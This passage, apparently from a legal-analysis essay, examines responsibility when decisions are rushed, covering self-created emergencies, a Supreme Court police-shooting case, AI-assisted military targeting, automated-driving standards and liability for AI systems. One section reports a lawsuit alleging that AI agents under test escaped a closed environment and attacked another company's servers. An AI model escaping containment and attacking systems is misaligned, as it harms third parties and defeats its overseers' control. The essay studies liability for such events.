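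In half of the longer trials, the screen should freeze after two seconds. If crews still caught more errors with more time, even with a frozen screen, the extra time to think would have helped them. If they improved only when the screen stayed live, the improvement would come mostly from new evidence, and designers could get much of the same benefit by making the machine keep checking before it recommended anything.

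Wrong recommendations would have to be rare, because people who meet an error every few minutes stay suspicious, so the experiment would have to be large. Suppose a longer window raised the share of wrong recommendations that crews caught from 50 to 70 per cent. To detect that by the usual statistical standards, the researchers would need about 93 wrong recommendations for each length of window. If one recommendation in 200 were wrong, as at the hospital, that would take 18,600 trials per window, or 186 operators with 100 trials each. About six in ten of those operators would never see a wrong recommendation.

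## Does it matter who used up the time?

People often run short of time because of something they or their superiors did earlier. A driver who speeds has less time to avoid a child in the road. Lawyers have long argued about how to treat people who plead an emergency they helped create.

### Emergencies of one's own making

Suppose a man drives into a forest in a camper van with a faulty exhaust, and a spark from it starts a fire that spreads towards a town. He burns a strip of a farmer's field to stop the fire, and the town survives. Burning the field would normally be a crime, but the lesser-harm defence seems to cover him. Should he lose the defence because the fire was his fault?

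Under section 3.02(2) of the *Model Penal Code*, a defendant's access to the lesser-harm defence depends on how he was at fault for the situation. If he brought it about negligently, he can't use the defence against a charge that requires only negligence. If he was reckless, meaning that he knew of a serious risk and ignored it, he can't use it against a charge that requires only recklessness. He can still use it against a charge that requires intent, such as intentionally burning a field. The *Maine Revised Statutes* contain a similar rule, limited to cases of imminent physical harm. But according to Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity*, the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general lesser-harm defence, so the Code's version matters more in universities than in courts.

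The Code treats self-defence differently. A person who provokes an attack loses the right to use deadly force only if he provoked it in the same encounter and in order to kill or seriously injure someone. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, found that several states were much stricter. Some of their statutes, read literally, denied self-defence to anyone who had "provoked" the attack, however innocently. If a man's choice of house paint enraged his neighbour into attacking him, he might have had no right to hit back. Other states denied the defence to the "initial aggressor" but usually restored it if he withdrew and made his withdrawal clear.

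The rule for states has the strictest wording. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state may plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state loses this plea under Article 25(2)(b) if it "has contributed to the situation of necessity", although lawyers generally take this to mean a substantial contribution. Armed self-defence has its own rules, so Article 25 would matter mainly to a government that damaged a foreign server without using force.

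### Judging each moment separately

Courts and scholars disagree about the man in the camper van. *Exculpation as Inculpation* (Christopher, 2017) reports that the criminal law mostly bars a defence that the defendant contrived. Most theorists would allow the defence but punish the defendant for contriving it.

Robinson set out the theorists' position in detail. On his account, a court should first ask whether burning the field was justified when the man did it, and it was. The court should then ask what he foresaw about the field when he set off with the faulty exhaust. If he planned all this to ruin the farmer, he is guilty of burning the field intentionally. If he knew there was a risk that he would end up having to burn the field, he is guilty of burning it recklessly. If no reasonable person would have foreseen that, he isn't liable for the field, though he may still be liable for the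 forest.

Robinson would keep the defence mainly because everyone should want the field burnt, whoever started the fire. If the man had no justification, the farmer could lawfully stop him and let the town burn. A stranger who helped him burn the field would be acting lawfully while he was committing a crime. Robinson also worries that the man might walk away if he expected to lose his defence. That worry seems weaker because, as Robinson points out, a man who walked away might be held responsible for the loss of the whole town.

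Robinson also finds the Code's rule unclear. The man may have been careless about the exhaust without being careless about a forest fire, let alone a farmer's field, and the rule doesn't specify which kind of carelessness counts. The rule also mentions only recklessness and negligence, so on a literal reading someone who started the fire on purpose would keep the full defence.

Larry Alexander, in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2021), thinks the Code is nearly right about this and that there is no deep problem to solve. He imagines Alice, who blows up a dam to flood Ben's farm. The water will now destroy a town unless she diverts it onto the farm, so she does. Diverting it was the right thing to do, but she is still guilty because of the explosion. Alexander thinks Alice's blame is complete once she sets off the dynamite, whatever happens next, while Robinson would also hold her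 responsible for the flooded farm.

One of Robinson's examples closely resembles the problem of fast machines. A mechanic knows that her car's accelerator sometimes sticks and that she would then need at least thirty seconds to slow down. She drives anyway, because the highway is straight and open. The accelerator jams, a line of schoolchildren crosses the road, and she kills four of them. She could do nothing once she saw them, so a court that considered only that moment would acquit her. Robinson would convict her of reckless or at least negligent homicide, because she set off knowing how much time she would need.

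A rule that simply removes the defence is easier to apply. Robinson's method requires evidence of what someone was thinking weeks or months earlier, which he admits can be hard to prove. It may be easier with an organisation, whose budgets and emails can serve as evidence.

But removing the defence works badly when one person uses up the time and another has to act. An analyst who gets twenty seconds to check a target usually didn't set that limit. Taking away his defence would punish him for his commander's decision, whereas Robinson's method can hold the commander responsible.

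### Five seconds on a Texas highway

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far back a court should look. On 28 April 2016 Roberto Felix, a law enforcement officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped a car that had outstanding toll violations. The driver, Ashtian Barnes, said that he didn't have his licence with him and that the car was a rental in his girlfriend's name. Felix told him several times to stop rummaging through some papers, and remarked that he could smell marijuana. Barnes thought he might have some identification in the boot, so Felix told him to open it. Barnes did so and switched off the engine. All this took less than two minutes.

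Felix then put his hand on his holster and told Barnes to get out. Barnes opened the door but started the engine again. Felix drew his gun and, as the car began to move, jumped on to the doorsill and shouted at Barnes not to move. Felix's head was above the roof, so he couldn't see inside. Two seconds after stepping on to the sill, he fired the first of two shots. Barnes was hit but managed to stop the car, about five seconds after it had started moving. He was dead before other officers arrived.

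Barnes's mother sued Felix for using excessive force. The lower courts ruled for Felix under a "moment-of-threat" rule, which allowed them to ask only whether he was in danger when he fired. They considered just the two seconds in which he was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life. Judge Higginbotham, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, ruled for Felix because precedent required it. In a separate opinion, he criticised the rule and said he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered more than those two seconds.

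The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. Justice Kagan wrote that the inquiry into police force "has no time limit" and that judges may not put on "chronological blinders". The instant of the shooting will often matter most, but earlier events affect how a reasonable officer would understand it, and they can help either side. For example, in a 2014 case the Court approved shots at a driver whose car had almost stopped, partly because he had just led the police on a five-minute chase and was still trying to escape.

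The Court left open what should happen when an officer creates the danger himself. Felix argued that an officer who makes a mistake doesn't lose the right to defend himself. The lower courts had never considered his jump on to the doorsill, so the justices sent the case back. Judges must now use the earlier minutes to understand what Felix faced, but the ruling doesn't settle whether they may hold the jump against him. On Robinson's approach, a court could find that the jump was unreasonable even if the shots were reasonable.

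The jump was a hurried decision too. Felix had at most about three seconds between the car's first movement and his step on to the sill. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by three colleagues, considered the alternatives, which were to let Barnes go, chase him or shoot at the tyres. Each was dangerous to somebody. Police chases reportedly killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022. A court that judged the jump separately would still have to give Felix the allowance for haste in Graham v. Connor. It would not have to give that allowance to a police department that had months to decide whether its officers may jump on to moving cars.

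### Twenty seconds a target

A military can create a shortage of time on a much larger scale. Amoroso and colleagues contrast nuclear warning, where the missile's flight time limits deliberation, with the way the Israeli army reportedly chose targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. They rely on two investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which quoted unnamed military sources. Automation had reportedly raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory, complained that there was no time to study a target in depth, and said superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced.

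The second investigation concerned Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people as suspected militants. A source recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The system was reportedly wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and some of the people it marked had a loose connection to militant groups or none.

The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. Records of how long the analysts spent on each file would help settle the disagreement.

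If the sources are right, the army created most of the shortage itself. A militant who is about to leave a building may give an attacker only minutes to strike. But analysts can investigate whether he is a militant at all days earlier, and his movements don't limit them to 20 seconds. Half an hour of checking for each of 100 targets a day would take 50 hours, which is a day's work for seven analysts on eight-hour shifts. (The 100 targets and the 20 seconds come from reports on different systems, so this is only a rough guide to the cost.)

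The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target. A check doesn't count as infeasible just because a commander assigned too few people to it.

Amoroso and colleagues go further, arguing that an army that uses such a system with a known 10 per cent error rate accepts the virtual certainty of attacking people it is not allowed to attack. That conclusion depends partly on how many wrong names the reviewers removed, which nobody outside the army knows. But confirming that a target was male would have removed very few wrong names.

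An analyst who made a mistake in those 20 seconds could fairly ask a court to consider how little time he had. His commander is more like the mechanic with the faulty accelerator, because the commander knew how long a proper check takes and set a pace that didn't allow it. The analyst's plea also gets weaker over time, because after a week of approving names he can't check, he knows he is approving them without a proper check.

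### One target every 86 seconds

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average.

This figure measures the gap between targets, not the time anyone spent on one, so it is not comparable with the 20 seconds reported from Gaza. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have approved many of the targets long before the war began.

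One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

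The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so it is too early to divide the blame between the software, the people who used it and those who supplied the intelligence. The findings would need to show when anyone last checked what the building was used for, what happened to the warnings, and how much time the final reviewer had.

A person who makes the final decision using outdated intelligence about a building will probably repeat the error in it, whether he has ten seconds or ten minutes. But schools don't move, so planners who choose when a bombing campaign starts can use the preceding weeks to find out which buildings are schools. They can't do this for a mobile missile launcher that appears on the second day and is about to fire. If the press reports about the intelligence are right, any shortage of time to check the school was largely induced.

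### When the enemy sets the pace

Commanders can reasonably reply that the other side is speeding up too. Amoroso and colleagues write that the fear of lagging behind already influences the doctrines of the leading military powers. They want designers to slow down the decisions with the highest stakes and, ideally, a treaty that requires human control. Without a treaty, a general who slowed down might lose soldiers.

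Whether a rival's speed makes the shortage of time inherent depends on what would happen if the particular decision took longer. In an artillery duel, each side tries to find the other's guns and fire first, and a crew that waits another minute may be killed in that time. The danger sets the time limit, even though both armies bought the equipment that made the duel so fast.

A headquarters that approves strikes on bridges and depots is usually in a different position, because no one gets shelled as a result of an analyst spending ten more minutes on one file. If it approves 100 strikes a day while its rival approves 200, it may lose ground over a month. But the general still induced the shortage of time, and competition only explains why.

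Suppose two armies each take ten minutes to decide on a strike, and each kills civilians by mistake once a month. One of them cuts the time to one minute and gains an advantage, so the other does the same. The advantage disappears, but each army now makes five such mistakes a month. Both generals can truthfully claim that slowing down alone would have been dangerous. But together they are making eight more fatal mistakes a month, and the victims had no part in the competition.

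The general who sped up second has a better case than the one who sped up first, because he was responding to something his enemy had actually done. In practice, each will claim that the other went first. A general who speeds up because he expects his enemy to do so is relying on a prediction, and his enemy can make the same prediction about him. If a court applied the wording of Article 25(2)(b) to both, neither could plead necessity, because each would have contributed to the situation. That would be harsh on an army that had only matched its attacker, which is a good reason to ask how much each contributed.

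Even the general who followed has no excuse for skipping precautions that would not slow him down. He could hire more analysts, update his maps and keep a current list of schools and hospitals without delaying approval of any strike. He could also offer his rival a mutual limit, and a refusal would strengthen his case considerably.

Competition can also lead one side to provoke the other. Alexander thinks that a gunman who taunts a farmer into a murderous attack may still defend himself, since the farmer is more to blame. The case is different if the gunman pretends to draw and the farmer reaches for his own gun in fear. If the gunman did this in order to kill the farmer, or was reckless about the risk of having to, he is guilty of homicide even though he fired to save his own life. An army that sends fast drones towards a border to test the other side's automatic defences runs the same risk.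 If those defences mistake the test for an attack and fire, the fact that the army was under fire doesn't by itself justify the resulting deaths.

### The copies the hospital didn't keep

The malware sets the two-second limit in the hospital case, so the shortage of time is inherent. But suppose the hospital could have kept offline copies of its records that the malware couldn't reach, and the chief executive refused to pay for them. With those copies, much less would have depended on the two seconds.

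Her refusal doesn't help the attackers. A householder who forgets to lock his door may still defend himself against a burglar. Similarly, Alexander thinks a woman isn't culpable for walking through Central Park at night with a gun, ready to shoot anyone who tries to rape her, even if the walk is imprudent. The innocent owner of a server has a much better complaint than the attackers, because he would bear a loss that the hospital could have avoided by spending its own money.

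Copies of the records would not have replaced the other defences. A hospital that let the malware run 400 times a year and restored its records each time would be restoring them more than once a day, so it would still normally cut its own network. The copies would matter most when cutting the network would endanger patients, which is also when the hospital has its best claim to disable an outside server. It could instead let the malware encrypt the records and then restore them from the copies.

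The missing copies should count more against the hospital if they would have worked in time. If restoring the records from them would have taken six hours and urgent care couldn't wait, the program would have faced the same choice even with them. If it would have taken ten minutes, the hospital disabled a clinic's server mainly because its chief executive had saved money on storage.

A rule that removed the defence altogether would require the program to let the records be lost, and the patients would suffer for a decision they had no part in. Under the *Model Penal Code*, the result would depend on the charge. If the hospital had been reckless about the copies, it would lose its defence to a charge of reckless damage, but not to a charge of intentional damage.

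Robinson's method seems fairer to both the patients and the clinic. The program could disable the server if no milder measure was left at that moment. A court would then ask what the chief executive foresaw when she refused the copies. If her engineers had warned her that the program would sometimes have to disable outside servers, some belonging to innocent people, she was reckless about the clinic's loss. If nobody had mentioned outside servers, she may have been careless only about her own hospital's records.

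## What standard of care should a machine meet, and who pays for its mistakes?

To find the hospital careless, a court needs some idea of what a careful hospital would have done, or what its program should have done. Lawyers call this the standard of care. For people, they usually set it by imagining a reasonable person in the defendant's position, under the same time pressure. The allowance for police officers in Graham v. Connor works this way. A program is neither slow nor frightened, so it seems odd to give its owner the same allowance, but it is harder to decide what a court should expect instead.

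### Whose clock the law should use

Suppose the hospital's program compares 5,000 possible responses in 50 milliseconds. If deliberation means comparing alternatives, the program has plenty of time to deliberate, and a court could rarely accept that a machine had "no moment for deliberation".

But the program compares responses by scoring each one with a formula that somebody wrote months earlier. If the formula leaves out patients who depend on outside servers, none of the program's 5,000 scores will account for those patients. An engineer who considered only two responses might still wonder what the server was for.

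Roscini doubts that anyone can turn reasonableness into computer code, and cites a 2019 ICRC report on the "semantic gap" between detecting an object and understanding what it means. That report is now out of date, because the best language models can discuss in detail whether a response was reasonable. But they may need seconds or minutes to work through a hard case, so a hospital with two seconds to respond has to use something faster and cruder, just as people decide less carefully when they have less time.

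A court could therefore ask what the program could check in the 1.9 seconds it had. Engineers can find out by replaying the alarm, a test nobody can run on a frightened man. They should also replay it on other programs that the hospital could reasonably have bought. Otherwise, the hospital could best protect itself in court by buying the least capable program on the market.

### Why a machine might have to do better

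A householder who hits a burglar too hard can say that he was terrified, but the owner of a security robot that does the same can't claim that the robot was terrified, or that he was, because he wasn't in the room.

A robot is also property, with no right to preserve itself. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes a robot that quietly follows a tired pedestrian home at night, at what its designers consider a polite distance, and then speeds up to pass her. If she reasonably thought that something was stalking her and smashed it, she would have a defence even though the robot was harmless. Because it is property, she could destroy it over a threat too small to justify serious force against a person. The paper suggests that courts may have to be more lenient than usual with people in her position, since robots are unfamiliar and have no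 widely understood signal for "I am backing off".

They write about people hitting robots, but their argument about property also matters when robots hit people. If a man swings a bat at a security robot, the robot should normally retreat or take the blow, since its owner may use only modest force to protect a machine. If the man turns on a bystander, the robot may have to stop him, but only the danger to the bystander can justify its use of force.

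Police robots raise the same issue with more at stake. In July 2016 the Dallas police cornered a gunman who had killed five officers, and killed him with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. The police chief said other options would have put officers in grave danger. Elizabeth Joh, an American law professor, asked in *Policing Police Robots* that year how rules on police force, which assume a human officer, should apply to machines. If a robot can go through the door first, the police lose a common reason for shooting quickly, because a suspect can shoot at the robot for a while before anyone has to respond. In Dallas, people made the decision and had time to discuss it, so they could hardly have claimed much allowance for haste.

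Roscini argues, though, that experience and empathy may lead people to more reasonable decisions about force than correlations and statistics do. That is a good reason to doubt that a machine will always judge better than a frightened person. But panic can't excuse a machine's mistakes, because machines don't panic.

### A careful driver with a stopwatch

Regulators have quantified the standard of care for automated driving. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane and control its speed. The version published by UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, lets these systems drive at up to 130 kilometres an hour. They must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. To help decide which collisions are preventable, an annex describes two imaginary "competent and careful" drivers, the simpler of whom can only brake.

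Suppose an automated car is travelling at 130 kilometres an hour, and a car in the next lane, travelling at 80, starts to drift in front of it. The gap between them closes at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second. The imaginary driver's response time starts once the other car is more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane.

| What the driver does | Time taken | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
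| Recognises the risk | 0.4 seconds | 5.6 metres |
| Starts to brake | 0.75 seconds | 10.4 metres |
| Builds up to full braking (0.774 times the force of gravity) | 0.6 seconds | 7.9 metres |
| Brakes fully until the speeds match | 1.5 seconds | 8.9 metres |

The driver therefore needs nearly 33 metres. The regulation measures the gap slightly later, when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the line. If the drift has been noticeable for 0.72 seconds by then, the shortest warning the regulation's cut-in rule allows for, the gap has already shrunk by 10 metres, so the driver needs about 23 metres at that point.

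If the gap at the line is 25 metres, the driver avoids the other car, so a crash would count as preventable. If the gap is 15 metres, he hits the other car while still going about 39 kilometres an hour faster, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

A formula in the main text sets the rule for the automated system itself. The system must avoid the other car if the time to collision, meaning the gap divided by the closing speed, is more than:

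closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 metres per second squared) + 0.35 seconds

Here that comes to 1.51 seconds, or 21 metres. The system must therefore avoid the crash at 25 metres but not at 15, the same results as for the imaginary driver. Between 21 and 23 metres, it must avoid a crash that the driver couldn't.

A human driver who starts braking 1.15 seconds after the drift becomes noticeable can't prevent the 15-metre crash, but a car that starts braking after half a second would avoid it. UNECE notes in the annex that automated systems may prevent some crashes that people can't, and its main text requires a system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. The human driver's performance is therefore the minimum standard, and a machine that can do better may be required to.

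Reacting faster can also be dangerous, however. Cars often wander a little in their lanes, and an automated car that braked hard whenever another car wobbled would soon cause a crash behind it. The imaginary driver uses some of the time allowed for recognising a risk to find out whether there is one.

The imaginary drivers may also be poor copies of real ones. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both imaginary drivers in simulations of 38 real near-crashes and found that they behaved rather differently from the real drivers, all of whom had avoided a crash. An imaginary driver who crashes where the real one didn't sets the standard too low.

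Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no such formula, but requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. A draft UN regulation for fully automated driving, which a UN working party backed in January 2026, also compares the system with a competent and careful driver. The draft relies mainly on the manufacturer's evidence that the whole system is safe, rather than on a formula for each manoeuvre.

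The same car can pass under one of these approaches and fail under another. Suppose a car model never speeds or gets tired, and so prevents a great many crashes, but occasionally hits a parked lorry that any careful driver would have seen. It might meet an overall standard like Britain's but fail a rule about stationary vehicles like the one in Regulation 157. The overall standard probably saves more lives, because it doesn't keep a safer car off the road over a rare fault. But that is little comfort to a lorry driver hit by a car that made a mistake no competent driver would make.

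Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) proposes that once computers are clearly safer than people at a task, people should be judged by what a computer would have done. No driver can reliably brake in half a second, but a court could ask why he hadn't switched on a system that can.

### When a state defends itself by mistake

A shopkeeper who reasonably mistakes an actor for a robber has a full defence in most American states, but a government that makes a similar mistake about another country may not have one.

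In 1987 and 1988 American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine badly damaged an American warship. In Oil Platforms (2003) the International Court of Justice held that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for the missile or the mine. The Court also held, as Roscini recounts, that the United States had not shown the platforms to be military targets, and that its wider operation after the mine was disproportionate, since the mine had damaged a single ship and killed nobody. The Court wrote that the requirement that force be necessary is "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'".

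Some lawyers conclude that a state that strikes because it wrongly believes it is under attack breaks the law, however reasonable the mistake. Their best argument is that the country it hits has done nothing wrong and may surely defend itself. If a reasonable mistake were a justification, both countries could be fighting each other lawfully. Governments also deserve less trust than a private person, because they have intelligence services and a long record of inventing attacks.

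Others reply that the law has to guide states that can't be certain of the facts. Roscini writes that a state must assess necessity and proportionality using all the information reasonably available at the time, which is hard to reconcile with judging the state purely by how things turned out. The judgment's wording also allows a narrower reading, in which rejecting any "measure of discretion" meant that the judges would decide for themselves whether force was necessary, instead of deferring to the government that used it. They could do that and still ask what the government had good reason to believe. This reading seems better, because a state facing a real missile can't wait for proof that would satisfy a court.

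The Court nearly had to settle the point when Iran sued the United States over Iran Air Flight 655. The United States maintained that the Vincennes had fired in self-defence. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability, and Iran dropped the case.

AI could make it harder for a state to call its mistake reasonable. Roscini argues that because AI will make more information available, it could "raise the bar" for what a state must find out before using force. A navy whose system had correctly tracked an airliner's climb could hardly argue that nobody could have known the plane was climbing. But a government might then leave the system switched off, or never buy it. To prevent that, a court would have to judge a government by what it could reasonably have found out as well as what it knew, and this would demand more of rich countries than of poor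 ones.

A government that relies on AI may also struggle to explain its actions. If nobody can reconstruct why the system identified an attack, the government has little to show judges who apply a strict and objective test.

### Paying for a justified act

So far the question has been whether the defender did wrong. A court can separately ask who should bear the loss.

In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds had just finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The wind repeatedly threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In Vincent v. Lake Erie (1910), Minnesota's highest court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. The shipowner would have owed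 nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock.

Britain uses a version of strict liability, or liability without fault, for self-driving cars. Under a 2018 Act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone wrote bad software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

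In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed strict liability for autonomous weapons, under which the state that used the weapon would pay even if nobody was at fault. Such a weapon might destroy a crowded market without anyone intending it or recklessly ignoring the risk, in which case nobody would be guilty of a war crime. In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to civilians harmed by lawful attacks of any kind. At present, a state has no duty to pay the families of civilians it kills by accident in a lawful attack. Having to pay would at least give governments a reason to count these deaths, though they might come to treat them as an expense. The larger obstacle is that the states that would owe the most would have to agree to the scheme.

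The Reynolds's owner owed money for a justified act, as did Pauline, who broke the pharmacy window to save a man's life. But if there had been only a light breeze, an offer of $500 wouldn't have entitled the crew to damage the dock. Compensation settles what is owed for a justified act. It partly makes up for an unjustified one but can't justify it. If it could, anyone rich enough could buy the right to damage other people's property.

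### Who answers for an AI system

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, which legislators passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

AB 316 does not impose strict liability. Defendants may still offer evidence that their system didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* discusses the bill alongside the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The hospital therefore couldn't defend itself in a California court by saying that the program had acted on its own, but it could still argue that it had been careful.

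Foreseeability is central to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. The office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

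The state is complaining about decisions people made beforehand, so the agents' speed is no excuse. The state also doesn't have to show that OpenAI could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. As Blycha and colleagues explain, negligence law requires that a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This reply may both help and hurt OpenAI, because it suggests that the company was no more careless than its rivals, but also that all of them could foresee the danger.

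California's case against OpenAI may end without a ruling on how careful an AI developer must be. The state relies on its laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants a judge to change OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and take away profits. Florida's suit over ChatGPT, filed in June, is more likely to produce such a ruling. Its ten counts include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

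The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. If the technology is too complex for the victim to prove the defect, a court may presume it. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, so a manufacturer's responsibility doesn't end when it ships the software.

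The victim must still show a defect, and a program can make a mistake without being defective. If the maker of the hospital's program openly advertised an error rate of 1 in 200, a court might find that the program was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work. A patient injured when the clinic's monitors failed could claim, but the clinic couldn't claim for its server.

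### The clinic's bill

The clinic's best claim is against the hospital. How strong it is depends partly on whether the clinic's server was really sending the malware.

If the program simply picked the wrong server, the hospital should pay. In Ranson v. Kitner, an Illinois case from 1889, wolf hunters shot a dog that looked very like a wolf, and the court made them pay for it even though their mistake was honest. The hospital's position is weaker than the hunters', because its chief executive could foresee about two such errors a year when she signed the order.

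If attackers had taken over the server and were sending malware from it, the clinic was innocent but its property was the source of the danger. The German Civil Code treats this situation differently from Vincent. Someone who sacrifices uninvolved property must compensate its owner, but someone who damages a thing to stop a danger coming from it owes nothing if the damage was necessary and proportionate and he wasn't to blame for the danger. The clinic might therefore have to bear the cost of its hijacked server. That seems fair if it had ignored security updates for a year, but harsh if it had done everything right.

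A simpler arrangement would follow the British rule for cars. The hospital's insurer would pay the clinic promptly in either case, then try to recover the money from the software supplier, from the attackers if they were found, or from the clinic itself if its security had been careless. The hospital chose the program and can insure against its errors, while the clinic may not know the program exists.

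A duty to pay compensation would not be enough by itself. Suppose a disabled server costs its owner $20,000 and an hour without non-urgent care costs the hospital $1,000. Disabling servers would cost the hospital about $40,000 a year in compensation, while cutting its own network 400 times would cost $400,000. A hospital that only had to pay compensation would disable the servers every time. It must therefore also show that disabling a server was necessary, which it usually can't do if it could safely have cut its own network instead.

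The clinic also has to find out whom to claim from. Its staff would see only a dead server, and they might reasonably blame the attackers. The hospital's records identify the server and describe what the program did to it, so the chief executive's order should require someone to telephone the owner the same day.
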